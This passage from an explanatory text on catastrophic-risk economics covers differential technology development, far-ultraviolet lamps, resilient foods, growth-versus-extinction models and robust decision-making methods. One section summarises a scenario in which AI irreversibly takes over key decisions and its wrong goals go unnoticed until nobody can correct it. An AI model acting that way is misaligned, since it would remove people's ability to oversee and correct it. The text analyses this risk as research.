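- Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself. Carbon capture removes emissions from a fossil-fuel power plant, and electronic locks on nuclear weapons make unauthorised use harder.
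- Defensive technologies leave the danger as it is and reduce the harm. He counts seat belts and airbags here.
- Substitute technologies provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal.

Solar power is also his example of deliberately speeding up a technology. The price of a panel fell by about 20% with every doubling of the total number shipped, so five doublings cut it to about a third. Cheaper panels sold in greater numbers, which lowered the price further. The original version of *Differential technology development* adds that the approach can still be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology.

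Someone has to judge which technologies are dangerous, and experts have got this badly wrong. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his research on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated his book and used it to design a stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks the judgement is easier when the danger comes from a defining feature of the technology. For example, people knew that nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones before anyone had built a nuclear weapon.

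Even when people agree on which technologies are protective, companies may not produce enough of them. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) points out that safety is often a public good, which markets undersupply because people benefit whether or not they pay. He considers a tax on technologies that harm third parties as one remedy.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defensive technology in a world where governments regulate AI only lightly, because defences would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction. If there were five kinds of weapon, and an independent 90% chance of an adequate defence against each, the chance of adequate defences against all five would be only 59%. Bostrom adds that some kinds of attack may keep their advantage over defence however far technology advances.

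A model in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) casts doubt on slowing science in general. Large organisations, which provide the defences, have the newest capabilities, and small organisations lag T years behind. If science grows at a rate g, and s and o are the shares of capabilities that are safe and offensive, the ratio of safe capabilities to the offensive ones in small organisations' hands is

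(s/o) × (1 + g)^T

With a lag of 20 years, raising growth from 2% to 4% a year increases this ratio by nearly half. Faster science is safer in the model even if it produces far more weapons than defences, because it widens the lead of the large organisations. But the large organisations are themselves the danger if one of them can safely strike first. A high average ratio also gives little protection if small organisations have one weapon that has no defence. The model is a stronger argument against slowing all technologies than against slowing a few especially dangerous ones.

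Sandbrink and his co-authors offer their approach as a way to generate options that people then examine more fully. They say it cannot replace wider governance of innovation.

### Policies compared with technologies

A ban has to work even on people who want to break it. Sandberg looked at bans from several centuries and concluded that they can succeed when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one body decides and enforces. Nuclear weapons need such facilities, and few people want human cloning. American export controls on encryption failed in the 1990s because code is easy to copy and send abroad. None of the bans he examined was fully effective, which matters if a single violation could be catastrophic. If twenty groups each have an independent 95% chance of obeying a ban, the chance that all of them obey is only 36%.

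A protective technology needs less agreement at the start. If ten funders each have an independent 20% chance of backing a useful project, there is an 89% chance that at least one does. But a technology that depends on its users' cooperation still has an enforcement problem. The American military, for example, resented the electronic locks on its nuclear weapons and was slow to fit them, and some officers may have set the codes to all zeros. Air filters avoid much of this problem because the people in a room benefit without doing anything.

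Policies and technologies also differ in how long they last. Sandberg notes that controls on nuclear weapons have depended more on political pressure than on law, so they could weaken if that pressure eased. The knowledge behind a vaccine is likely to survive a change of government, although factories and stockpiles still need money.

That durability is a drawback if the intervention turns out to be a mistake. Nobody can uninvent a machine the way a government can repeal a licensing rule. Policies can also have lasting effects. Drug prohibition drastically reduced scientific research on the banned drugs, and research on psychedelics is only now recovering. A surveillance system has the drawbacks of both policies and technologies, because the law that limits it is easy to change and the system itself is hard to remove.

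Both policies and technologies can serve someone else's purposes. Canada prohibited margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry lobbied for it. Bostrom describes how a country could protect its nuclear missiles in hardened silos to survive an attack. But with enough silos, it would have so many missiles that its rival would fear a first strike. An analyst who classed the silos as purely defensive would miss this.

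### Defences that work against any airborne pathogen

The virus-collecting programme helps only if the next pandemic comes from an animal virus that the collectors have found. An intervention later in the chain doesn't need that assumption, because pandemics from animals, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks all have to spread from person to person, and many would do so through the air.

Suppose the collection has a 30% chance of containing the next pandemic virus, and that if it does, a vaccine prepared in advance would prevent 90% of the harm. The vaccine then reduces the expected harm by 27%. A general defence that prevents only half the harm, but works on 90% of possible pandemics, reduces the expected harm by 45%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a weaker measure can do more good because it depends on fewer assumptions.

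Far-ultraviolet lamps are one candidate. They shine short-wavelength ultraviolet light into occupied rooms to inactivate viruses and bacteria in the air, whatever species these belong to. Let R be the number of people each infected person goes on to infect, a the share of infections that happen in rooms with lamps, and e the share of those infections that the lamps prevent. The new number is

R × (1 − ae)

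An outbreak shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other person on average. If R is 3, the share of infections that the lamps prevent, ae, has to be more than two thirds. Lamps that prevent 90% of infections in the rooms where they are installed would therefore have to be in the rooms where 74% of all infections happen. Lamps in offices and schools would not be enough if many people catch the disease at home. If the lamps were in the rooms where half of all infections happen, R would fall to 1.65, and masks or other measures would have to prevent 39% of the remaining infections, compared with 67% without lamps.

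Besides showing a high kill rate in a test chamber, researchers therefore have to measure e in real rooms, where air moves and people stand close together, and check that years of exposure do not harm eyes, skin or indoor air. The relevant cost is that of covering enough of the right rooms. If the lamps also prevent ordinary influenza, they do some good even if no severe pandemic comes, so the case for them depends less on the prediction.

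Untargeted sequencing reduces the assumptions behind detection. A normal test can only detect a virus that someone has already identified, whereas untargeted sequencing reads all the genetic material it can in a sample, such as sewage, and analysts look for unfamiliar sequences that become more common. If cases double every four days, an alarm that comes twelve days earlier comes when there are one eighth as many infections, but it is useless unless a government acts on it. Early warning requires a lot of sequencing because a new virus will at first make up a tiny part of any sample, though Sandberg notes that the price of sequencing has been falling exponentially.

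Some assumptions remain in both cases. Lamps would do little against a disease that insects carry, and an attacker who knew about the lamps might choose such a disease. Vaccines against a whole class of viruses, which Sandberg suggests, would work however the virus spread, but only if it belonged to that class.

### Food without normal sunlight

No single policy would prevent a nuclear war, a huge volcanic eruption and an asteroid impact, but each could fill the upper atmosphere with soot, sulphur compounds or dust, which would block sunlight and ruin harvests for years. Foods that people can produce without normal sunlight could replace some of the lost harvests in all three cases. Mushrooms and certain seaweeds grow with little light, and factories can produce other foods by feeding natural gas to microbes. Convergence Analysis mentions that ALLFED, an organisation that works on feeding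 people in global disasters, has built a quantitative model of a package of such measures.

The most important number may be how quickly production can grow. In an invented example, farms produce only 40% of the food people need each year for five years, and the world starts with enough stored food for six months. If the stores cover the missing 60%, they last ten months, and new foods have to supply that 60% by then. A factory that makes cheap protein but takes three years to build would open too late for most of the people it was meant to feed. Price matters too, because people can starve when food is available but they can't afford it.

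A solution that works against three causes is better than one that works against only the first by whatever benefit the second and third add. Suppose the chances of a sunlight-blocking disaster this century are 8% from nuclear war, 1.5% from a volcano and 0.5% from an asteroid (again, invented figures). If resilient foods would halve the deaths in each case, and the disasters are equally deadly, 80% of the expected benefit comes from nuclear war. War is also the cause most likely to destroy the factories, ports and trade agreements that the plan depends on, and if the foods failed only in that case, that 80% would be lost.

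A planner could respond by choosing foods that need less industry. Seaweed farms and simple methods of growing mushrooms might survive the loss of an electricity grid better than a factory that makes protein from gas. They may also produce less food or cost more, so a plan that doesn't assume industry survives could be worse in disasters where it does.

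## Estimating an intervention's effect in a model: economic growth and extinction risk

Analysts estimate an intervention's effect by running a model with and without it and comparing the results. They keep the other assumptions the same in both runs but let people in the model respond to the intervention. For instance, if ultraviolet lamps led people to stop wearing masks, the run with the lamps should include the resulting infections.

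An intervention's effect is harder to estimate when it changes the whole economy. For example, slowing down all technology to reduce the risk of human extinction would postpone dangerous inventions, but also postpone defences and leave people with less money for safety. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use a model to compare these effects. Under most of the assumptions they consider, slowing technology down either raises the chance of eventual extinction or leaves it unchanged.

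### A model in which growth is dangerous and safety costs money

A planner in the model decides at each moment how much people give up for safety. The hazard rate depends on that decision and on technology:

m = m̃ · C^ε · x^β

- m is the hazard rate, here the chance per year of extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss.
- m̃ is a constant that sets the overall level of danger.
- C is potential consumption, or what people could consume if they gave up nothing for safety. It grows as technology improves.
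- x is the share of C that people actually consume, so actual consumption is c = Cx. They give up the rest by paying for things like pandemic detection, or by banning risky ways of producing goods.
- ε measures how dangerous growth is. A 1% rise in C raises the hazard by about ε%.
- β measures how well safety spending works. A 1% cut in x lowers the hazard by about β%.

(Trammell and Aschenbrenner use different letters for the same equation, which they write as δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β.)

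In their simulation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set ε at 1 and β at 2, and let C grow by 2% a year. They put today's hazard at about 0.1% a year, to match a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern's review of climate change.

Without any safety spending, x is always 1 and the hazard grows by 2% a year. After T years the cumulative hazard is 0.05 × (e^(0.02T) − 1), so humanity has a 73% chance of surviving the next century and a 7% chance of surviving the next two. Extinction is eventually certain because the cumulative hazard grows without limit. When the planner chooses x, the chance that the catastrophe never happens is about 65%.

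In the run with safety spending, the hazard rises to a peak of a little under 0.2% a year, about 25 years after the present, and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve. Economists use "Kuznets curve" for a problem that gets worse as a country starts to grow richer and later improves, as some have argued pollution does. Early on, people are poor enough that extra consumption is worth more to them than extra safety, so the planner spends nothing on safety. Later they have more to lose, and another 1% of consumption means less to them, so the planner starts spending on safety.

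People already spend money on preventing catastrophes, so the model's long period without any safety spending is unrealistic. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge this and show that a slightly different hazard equation makes the spending start gradually without changing the long-run outcome.

### When safety spending is enough

Humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely in this model only if β is greater than ε and the value people place on extra consumption falls fast enough as they get richer.

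If people never consumed more than they do today and devoted all further growth to safety, x would fall in proportion to 1/C and the hazard would change in proportion to C^(ε−β). The hazard would therefore fall as C rises only if β exceeds ε. With ε = 1 and β = 2, a fourfold rise in C cuts the hazard to a quarter. With ε = 2 and β = 1.5, the same rise doubles it. In the second case, people could become safe only by consuming less and less until they had nothing, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard as another way of destroying civilisation.

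In an earlier paper, also titled *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner divided the cases in a similar way and found that catastrophe may be unavoidable if a larger economy adds a lot of risk and research soon yields diminishing returns.

Even when safety spending works well, people have to be willing to pay for it. The model represents this with a utility function, which converts consumption into well-being:

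u(c) = (c^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ)

The number γ is the curvature of u(c). When γ is 1, u(c) is the logarithm of c, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. Survival requires γ to be greater than 1.

The reason lies in the planner's choice of x. If she lets people consume 1% more, their gain is proportional to c^(1−γ). But the hazard also rises by β%, and the expected loss is that increase multiplied by V, the value of the future that a catastrophe would destroy. Once she has started spending on safety, she chooses x so that the gain and the loss are equal:

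c^(1−γ) = β · m · V

This gives m = c^(1−γ)/(βV). If γ is 1.5, utility has an upper limit, so V eventually stops growing. From then on, a fourfold rise in consumption halves the hazard. If γ is 0.5, V grows as fast as c^(1−γ), and the hazard stops falling.

The table uses ε = 1, β = 2, growth of 2% a year, and a planner who discounts future well-being by 2% a year.

| Curvature γ | Hazard in the long run | Chance that the catastrophe never happens |
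| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Settles at 0.5% a year | 0 |
| 1 | Falls roughly as 1/t, where t is the number of years | 0 |
| 1.5 | Falls by about 0.4% a year | About 65% |

At a constant hazard of 0.5% a year, the chance of lasting another thousand years is less than 1%. With γ = 1 the hazard keeps falling, but too slowly to make long-term survival likely. If it is 1/t, a civilisation that reaches year 1,000 has a 50% chance of a catastrophe by year 2,000, and one that reaches year 2,000 has a 50% chance of a catastrophe by year 4,000.

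The discount rate doesn't appear in either condition, so even a planner who cares little about the distant future gives humanity some chance of surviving if β exceeds ε and γ exceeds 1. A more patient planner improves that chance by starting to spend on safety sooner.

### Speeding technology up or slowing it down

To test a change in the speed of technological progress, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add up the risk by level of technology instead of by year. Each level contributes its hazard multiplied by the time people spend there. If people pass through a level twice as fast, they face its hazard for half as long.

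In one example, C jumps overnight by 22%, as much as it would grow in ten years. People skip ten years of danger, so the cumulative hazard falls by about 0.011 and the chance of survival rises by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year halt at today's technology would lower the chance of survival by about 0.6 points. A permanent halt would make extinction certain, because people would face a hazard of 0.1% a year forever.

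These effects are tiny compared with the effect of changing an assumption. Lowering γ from 1.5 to 1 reduces the chance of survival from 65% to zero. The example is therefore better evidence about the direction of the effect than about its size, though the direction can also change with the assumptions.

Slower technology can be better if extinction is certain at any speed, because an analyst would then care about how long humanity lasts. With γ = 0.5, growth raises the hazard to 0.5% a year, and once it settles there, humanity lasts about 200 more years on average. Stopping growth now would keep the hazard at today's 0.1%, for an average of 1,000 years, though it wouldn't prevent extinction.

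Faster technological growth can also lower the chance of survival if safety doesn't keep up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures divide the hazard by (1 + t)², however fast technology grows. If the danger from technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is 14%. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* suggested that safety might not keep up because countries may spend money on dangerous technology for fear of being conquered, however rich they are.

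The direction also depends on where the danger comes from. So far the hazard has depended on which technologies exist, but some dangers come from the act of discovery, as in Bostrom's urn. To include these, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard depend on the speed of technological change raised to a power, ζ. Doubling the speed then multiplies the hazard per year by 2^ζ and halves the time, so the total risk from a given stretch of progress changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1):

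| ζ | Total risk when people go through the same progress twice as fast |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Half as much |
| 1 | Unchanged |
| 2 | Twice as much |

This table holds safety spending fixed. If the planner is already spending on safety and adjusts it to the new speed, a brief acceleration raises risk only when ζ exceeds 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the numbers from the simulation. That threshold is probably too high, because the equation assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once, as monitoring sewage for new viruses might. But every laboratory has to buy its own protective equipment. If all the danger comes from discovery, stopping altogether is also the safest option, although going more slowly may not help.

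Danger might instead depend on what people build. The essay *existential risk and growth deep dive 3* suggests that a civilisation could safely know how to make nuclear weapons if it never made any. In that case, controls on production could prevent the danger without slowing research.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people richer and safer.

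Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result is about speeding up every technology together, and people in the model become safe partly because they eventually regulate very strictly. So none of this is an argument against regulating dangerous technologies.

### If nobody can improve safety later

The planner in this model can always spend more on safety when the danger grows. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider a future in which she might lose that option. They expect that if AI could do all economically valuable work better than people, it would end up making the most important decisions, because businesses that kept slower humans in charge would lose to competitors. They also expect this change to be irreversible, so humanity would have to live with whatever goals the AI had at the time.

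People might not immediately notice that those goals were wrong. Growiec and Prettner describe cases where the risk of extinction builds up unnoticed for some time, or where the AI becomes dangerous only after it learns something new or gains a new ability. By then, nobody could correct the AI.

For a rough calculation, suppose x stays fixed from the day the AI takes over, and the hazard starts at 0.1% a year and grows as fast as the economy. Growiec and Prettner think output growth could rise towards 20–30% a year. At 20% growth, extinction becomes more likely than not within 25 years, compared with about 135 years at 2%. Halving x just before the takeover would cut the starting hazard to a quarter but delay the 50% point by only seven years. These figures come from extending Trammell and Aschenbrenner's hazard equation, and they assume that the AI's goals are wrong in a way that becomes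 more dangerous as the economy grows.

This growing danger would not exist if the AI had the right goals from the start, so work on its goals before the takeover is much more valuable than a one-off cut in the starting hazard. Growiec and Prettner conclude that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal for such work. If she could not reduce the risk to zero, she might prefer not to build the AI.

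### How much risk growth is worth

Growiec and Prettner assume that utility has an upper limit, which is why their planner might refuse to build the AI. They note that without this limit, enormous wealth could make up for a chance of extinction. They cite the economist Charles Jones, who examined this choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024).

Clancy's *when technology goes bad* explains the basic set-up of Jones's models. Each innovation raises people's consumption by a constant proportion but has a small chance of killing them. Whether they choose to keep innovating depends on how much they value extra consumption relative to staying alive.

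Trammell and Aschenbrenner work out when to stop growth in what they describe as an essentially equivalent model. Suppose each 1% of growth carries a 0.1% chance of extinction, so that doubling consumption carries about a 7% chance. Growth of 1% is worth 1% of a year's consumption in every future year. A 0.1% chance of extinction reduces the expected value of being alive in each of those years by 0.1%. People should therefore stop growth when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

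Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation puts that ratio at about four today. How quickly it reaches ten depends on the curvature of the utility function:

| Curvature γ | How many times richer people become before stopping | Total chance of extinction they accept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | They never stop | 100% |
| 1 | 403 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 4 | 13% |
| 2 | 2.2 | 8% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 4% |

All five rows start with the same value of life and the same danger from growth. With γ = 0.8, a year of life is never worth more than five times a year's consumption, so people keep pursuing growth until they go extinct. With γ = 2, unlimited wealth would raise a year's well-being by only a quarter, so people should refuse any single gamble with more than a 20% chance of extinction, whatever it offered.

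Economists often estimate γ to be between 1 and 2, and the acceptable risk changes more within that range than between 2 and 3. The calculation also counts only the benefits of consumption. People might reasonably accept more risk if the technology also cured diseases.

### Clancy's estimate for faster science

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) models both income and health. The intervention is a grant that makes scientific institutions more effective, for example by paying for trials of different ways to fund research. Compared with science continuing at its usual pace, the grant makes people richer and healthier sooner, but it also brings forward the knowledge needed to engineer deadly viruses. Once that knowledge arrives, the annual risk of a biological catastrophe jumps to a higher level.

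In Clancy's preferred model, the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. He estimates that if the new dangers cannot end civilisation, they would have to kill about 0.15% of the population each year to outweigh the benefits of science. In a world of eight billion people, that is 12 million deaths a year.

For estimates of the actual danger, he uses a forecasting tournament with 170 participants. About half were superforecasters, people with a good record of predicting events over short periods, and the rest were experts in relevant subjects. They made their own forecasts, discussed them within their group, and then debated them with members of the other group. These were their median answers, after all the discussion, for the chance that a genetically engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity within a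 five-year period:

| Group | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2050 | By the end of 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |

Clancy estimates that the experts' forecasts imply an annual death rate 20 times that of the superforecasters. Even so, he finds that the best forecasts of these deaths are well below 0.15% a year. If extinction were impossible, his model would favour faster science.

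The two groups disagree much more about extinction. The experts' annual probability is 140 times as high as the superforecasters', which is enough to change whether faster science is a good idea. Using the experts' forecasts in one version of the model, Clancy finds that faster science is a bad idea for anyone who thinks humanity's future is worth more than 100 years of present well-being. With the superforecasters' forecasts, that threshold would be far higher, at about 14,000 years if it rose in proportion as the probability fell.

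Someone could therefore accept the experts' probabilities and still support the grant because she cares mainly about people alive today, or accept the superforecasters' probabilities and oppose it because she expects humanity to have millions of good years ahead.

Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. He regards the tournament as the best available source, and nobody has an obviously better one, but its incentives were weakest for the extinction forecasts, on which his result depends most. The organisers offered prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030. For some other questions, they rewarded participants for predicting their peers' answers, which may help to reveal careless answers but can't show whether the group is right about extinction.

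The experts' medians do have something in common with a Kuznets curve. They imply an annual risk of about 0.36% between 2030 and 2050, and only 0.05% for the rest of the century. If a dangerous period really is that short, the order in which technologies arrive matters a great deal. Clancy considers the possibility that AI companies develop the defences independently of academic science. The grant would then bring the dangerous viruses forward without bringing the defences forward, so people would spend longer in danger. (The medians for different dates may come from different people, so the pattern may not match any one expert's view.)

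### Exponents that nobody has measured

Clancy could at least take probabilities from the tournament, but there is no comparable source for ε, and the evidence for β is poor. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much AI safety research reduces the hazard.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner try to estimate β from work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley. Shulman and Thornley think that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over a decade would lower the chance of an existential catastrophe in that decade from 1.85% to 1.75% or less. That is a reduction of about 5% for less than 0.07% of world consumption over the decade. Those numbers imply that β is at least 86.7, whereas the simulation uses 2. Giving up 1% of consumption would cut the hazard by 58% if β is 86.7 and by 2% if β is 2.

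The higher value makes survival more likely, but it rests on a judgement about how much the spending would achieve, and it applies only to the first small amount spent on safety. In the simulation, people eventually devote most of their potential consumption to safety. Whether they survive depends on the value of β at that point, after they have bought the cheapest and most effective protection, and an estimate from today's spending gives little information about that later value.

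The same problem affects γ. Economists have estimated it from the choices of people with ordinary incomes, such as how much to work, but the model applies the result to people who may be hundreds of times richer. If γ were above 1 at today's incomes and fell below 1 at much higher ones, the simulation would be wrong about the period in which the hazard is supposed to disappear.

An analyst therefore has little reason to trust the figure of 65%. But some of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's results don't require exact values. They prove that, for a broad class of hazard equations, speeding up all technology never lowers the chance of long-term survival if γ exceeds 1, the danger comes from technologies that already exist, and a planner chooses safety spending well. This refutes the common argument that slowing all technology would make humanity safer merely because new technologies have made the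 world more dangerous. Anyone who makes this argument also has to claim that governments will respond badly, that discovery itself is the main danger, or that extinction is certain and delay is the best anyone can do.

Unmeasured exponents also matter less when an analyst can calculate the value at which her recommendation would change. Clancy's 0.15% is such a value, and someone who distrusts both groups of forecasters can still consider whether 12 million deaths a year is plausible. Growth models have similar thresholds at β = ε and γ = 1, but it is much harder to judge which side of them the world is on, because no society has ever spent most of its income on preventing its own extinction.

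## Testing an intervention across thousands of combinations of assumptions

In the growth model, changing γ from 1.5 to 1 lowered the chance of survival from 65% to zero while every other number stayed the same. This is a sensitivity analysis, in which analysts try a different model, scenario or number and see whether their conclusion holds. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), which covers models that join the economy to the climate, calls it the most common way to deal with deep uncertainty. If analysts change only one number at a time, they know exactly what caused any change in the result.

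But a plan can pass every one of those tests and still fail when two assumptions are wrong together. For example, the ultraviolet lamps reduce the number of people each infected person infects from R to R × (1 − ae), where a is the share of infections that happen in rooms with lamps and e is the share of those that the lamps prevent. Suppose planners expect R to be 2.5, a to be 80% and e to be 90%. The outbreak grows if R × (1 − ae) is above 1.

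| What the planners change | R | a | e | New number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 2.5 | 80% | 90% | 0.70 |
| More infectious virus | 3.5 | 80% | 90% | 0.98 |
| Fewer infections in rooms with lamps | 2.5 | 70% | 90% | 0.93 |
| Weaker lamps | 2.5 | 80% | 80% | 0.90 |
| More infectious virus, and fewer infections in rooms with lamps | 3.5 | 70% | 90% | 1.30 |
| All three | 3.5 | 70% | 80% | 1.54 |

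The lamps pass all three single tests, so a planner who stopped there would call them safe. Testing one assumption at a time misses more combinations as the number of assumptions grows. Ten assumptions, each with a low, middle and high value, have 59,049 combinations, and changing one at a time from the middle covers only 21 of them.

### Exploratory modelling and Robust Decision Making

Exploratory modelling means running a model many times under different assumptions to learn how the results depend on them. Each run shows only what would happen if one set of assumptions were true, whereas a forecaster looks for the most accurate inputs and relies on the output. A model far too crude to forecast the next century may still be good enough for exploratory modelling if it includes the causes that matter.

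Robust Decision Making is a procedure for designing policies with the help of such runs. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes it as a combination of exploratory modelling, scenarios, decision analysis and assumption-based planning, the method that Dewar and his colleagues developed for the US Army. The steps are roughly these:

1. List the uncertainties, the options, the causal relations that connect them to the results, and the measures of success.
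2. Choose a range for each uncertainty and draw many combinations from those ranges. Each combination is one possible future.
3. Run every option in every future.
4. Record the results, and the regret, which is the gap between an option's result in a future and the best that any option achieves there.
5. Decide what counts as failure, and look for what the futures in which an option fails have in common.
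6. Revise the option to deal with those futures, and run everything again.

In the lamp example, the uncertainties are R, a and e. The options might be lamps, masks, both or neither. The causal relation is the formula, and the measure of success is whether the outbreak shrinks. A serious study would use several measures, including cost and deaths, and report them separately so that people with different values could look at the one they cared about.

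Lempert calls the process around these steps "deliberation with analysis". The people who make the decision or are affected by it can help draw up the list, examine the failures and suggest revisions. Some disagreements then don't have to be settled before the work begins. If two officials disagree about how infectious the next pandemic virus will be, the runs can include both of their values of R.

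Ten assumptions with five values each have nearly ten million combinations, too many to run through a slow model, so researchers often use a Latin hypercube sample instead. To draw 1,000 futures, they divide each assumption's range into 1,000 equal slices and use every slice exactly once, pairing the slices of different assumptions at random. This spreads each assumption's values evenly across its range, however many assumptions there are. The sample can still miss a small region where several assumptions take extreme values at once.

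Analysts have to test every option in the same futures. If they happened to test the lamps against mild viruses and the masks against severe ones, the results wouldn't show which works better. Regret also helps to distinguish a bad option from a bad future. Epidemiologists often put the R of measles at 12 to 18, and neither the lamps nor ordinary masks would stop a new virus that contagious. An official who chose one over the other would have little to regret, even though both would fail.

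The lamp formula is simple enough to try on a full grid. Let R be 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 or 3.5, let a be 70%, 75%, 80%, 85% or 90%, and let e be 80%, 85%, 90% or 95%. That makes 100 futures. The outbreak still grows in 20 of them. (In one more, the new number is exactly 1, which counts here as a success.)

### Wonderland

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out this approach at length in their book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). They asked what governments should do in the near term so that the world could grow richer over the following century without ruining its environment. They generated futures with a version of Wonderland, a simple simulation of the world's population, economy and environment.

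The options covered only the near term, since no government can decide what its successors will do in 2080. Policies that fixed the pace of the clean-up in advance did not work well across so many futures. A slow pace was dangerous if the environment was fragile, and a fast one wasted money if cleaner technology was coming anyway. Policies that set a near-term goal and let later governments revise it were more promising.

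Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2006), in *Despite Deep Scientific Uncertainty, Long-Term Problems Can Be Tackled*, describe a simulation in which growing population and wealth increase pollution and innovation reduces it. They tested near-term policies that included a cap-and-trade system, in which a government limits total pollution and companies buy and sell permits to pollute. Some of the simulated futures included sudden changes in technology or in what people value. They found groups of futures in which the original policy did badly and used them to improve it step by step.

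Some arithmetic, much simpler than Wonderland's, shows how a cap can do well in one future and badly in another. Suppose a cap holds pollution at today's level for fifty years. The economy grows at a rate g, and pollution per unit of output falls by itself at a rate d. By the end, the cap has to remove this share of the pollution that there would otherwise be:

1 − e^(−50(g − d))

If g is 2% and d is 1.5%, the share is 22%. If g is 3% and d is 0.5%, it is 71%, and permits could become so expensive that voters abandon the policy. If d is larger than g, the cap never has any effect.

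One possible repair is a safety valve, in which the government promises to sell extra permits at a fixed price so that companies never have to pay more than that. This fixes the policy's failure in futures where cutting pollution is very expensive. But the extra permits also allow more pollution, and in some futures the environment can't absorb it. An analyst who tested the revised policy only on the futures where the old one failed could miss this problem, so she has to run the whole set again.

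Popper and colleagues call their case illustrative and the resulting approach only "potentially robust", which seems about right because the model is simplified. The study is better evidence that researchers can use the procedure on a hundred-year problem than it is for any particular pollution policy.

### Finding what the failures have in common

If a policy fails in 2,000 simulated futures, each described by thirty numbers, a list of those futures is too long to help much in improving the policy. Scenario discovery uses an algorithm to search many model runs for the combinations of assumptions in which an intervention fails. Each scenario it finds is a set of futures in which the policy misses its goals. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) contrasts this approach with traditional scenario planning, which picks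 scenarios by qualitative methods.

The standard algorithm is the Patient Rule Induction Method, or PRIM, which comes from the statisticians Friedman and Fisher. It looks for a box, meaning a range for each of a few assumptions, that contains mostly failures. It works like this:

1. Start with a box that contains every run.
2. For each assumption, consider cutting off a thin slice of runs with the highest values, or a thin slice with the lowest.
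3. Make whichever cut leaves the highest share of failures in the box.
4. Repeat until the box would become too small.

Afterwards the algorithm can try pasting slices back on, in case it cut too much. *Cross-validation and Peeling Strategies for Survival Bump Hunting using Recursive Peeling Methods* (2015) gives the two settings that control the cutting: the fraction that each cut removes and the smallest box allowed. PRIM is called "patient" because each cut removes only a small fraction. With cuts of 5%, it needs 20 cuts to get from 1,000 runs to about 360. With cuts of 30%, it needs only three, and a bad early choice is much harder to make up for.

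Two numbers describe how good a box is:

coverage = failures in the box / all failures

density = failures in the box / all runs in the box

Suppose an intervention fails in 200 of 1,000 runs, and a box of 150 runs contains 120 of the failures. Coverage is 120/200, or 60%, and density is 120/150, or 80%. A run in the box is four times as likely to fail as a run picked at random. But the other 80 failures are among the 850 runs outside the box, and the intervention needs some other defence against those.

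Either number is easy to maximise alone. A box around all 1,000 runs has 100% coverage and a density of only 20%. A box around one failing run has 100% density and covers 0.5% of the failures. PRIM leaves behind a series of boxes between these extremes, and a person chooses one. In the lamp example, its cuts produce these boxes, among others:

| Box | Runs | Failures | Coverage | Density |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
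| Everything | 100 | 20 | 100% | 20% |
| R at least 3 | 40 | 18 | 90% | 45% |
| R at least 3, a at most 80% | 24 | 17 | 85% | 71% |
| R at least 3, a at most 75% | 16 | 14 | 70% | 88% |
| R of 3.5, a at most 75% | 8 | 8 | 40% | 100% |

The box with 88% density is probably the most useful, because a health minister could remember it as one sentence: the lamps usually fail if each infected person would infect at least three others and no more than three quarters of infections happen in rooms with lamps. None of these boxes limits e, the strength of the lamps, because limiting e never improved the box as much as limiting R or a. Strength still matters, since the lamps fail in 8 of the 25 runs with the lowest e and in 3 of the 25 with the highest.

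Analysts also want a box that people can understand, so they prefer one that restricts few assumptions. PRIM's main advantage over CART, an algorithm that splits the runs into a tree of smaller and smaller groups, is that its results are easier to understand. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025), a study of green cities and stress, reports that CART often gets better coverage and density, but CART tends to need too many regions to be practical for planning.

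Boxes have straight sides, but the lamps fail below a curve, where ae is less than 1 − 1/R, so a box tends to include some successes or leave out some failures. *REDS* (2019) mentions a variant of PRIM that uses slanted boundaries. These can fit better, but a rule about 0.6 times one assumption minus 0.8 times another is harder to discuss in a meeting.

With too few runs, PRIM can find a box that looks good only by luck, and it probably will if there are thirty assumptions and only a dozen failures. To guard against this, an analyst can use half the runs to find the box and the other half to check its density. If the simulation is slow, she can also let an algorithm choose each new run from the region where it has too little data, an approach that *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* describes as promising.

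### A renewable energy policy in 882 futures

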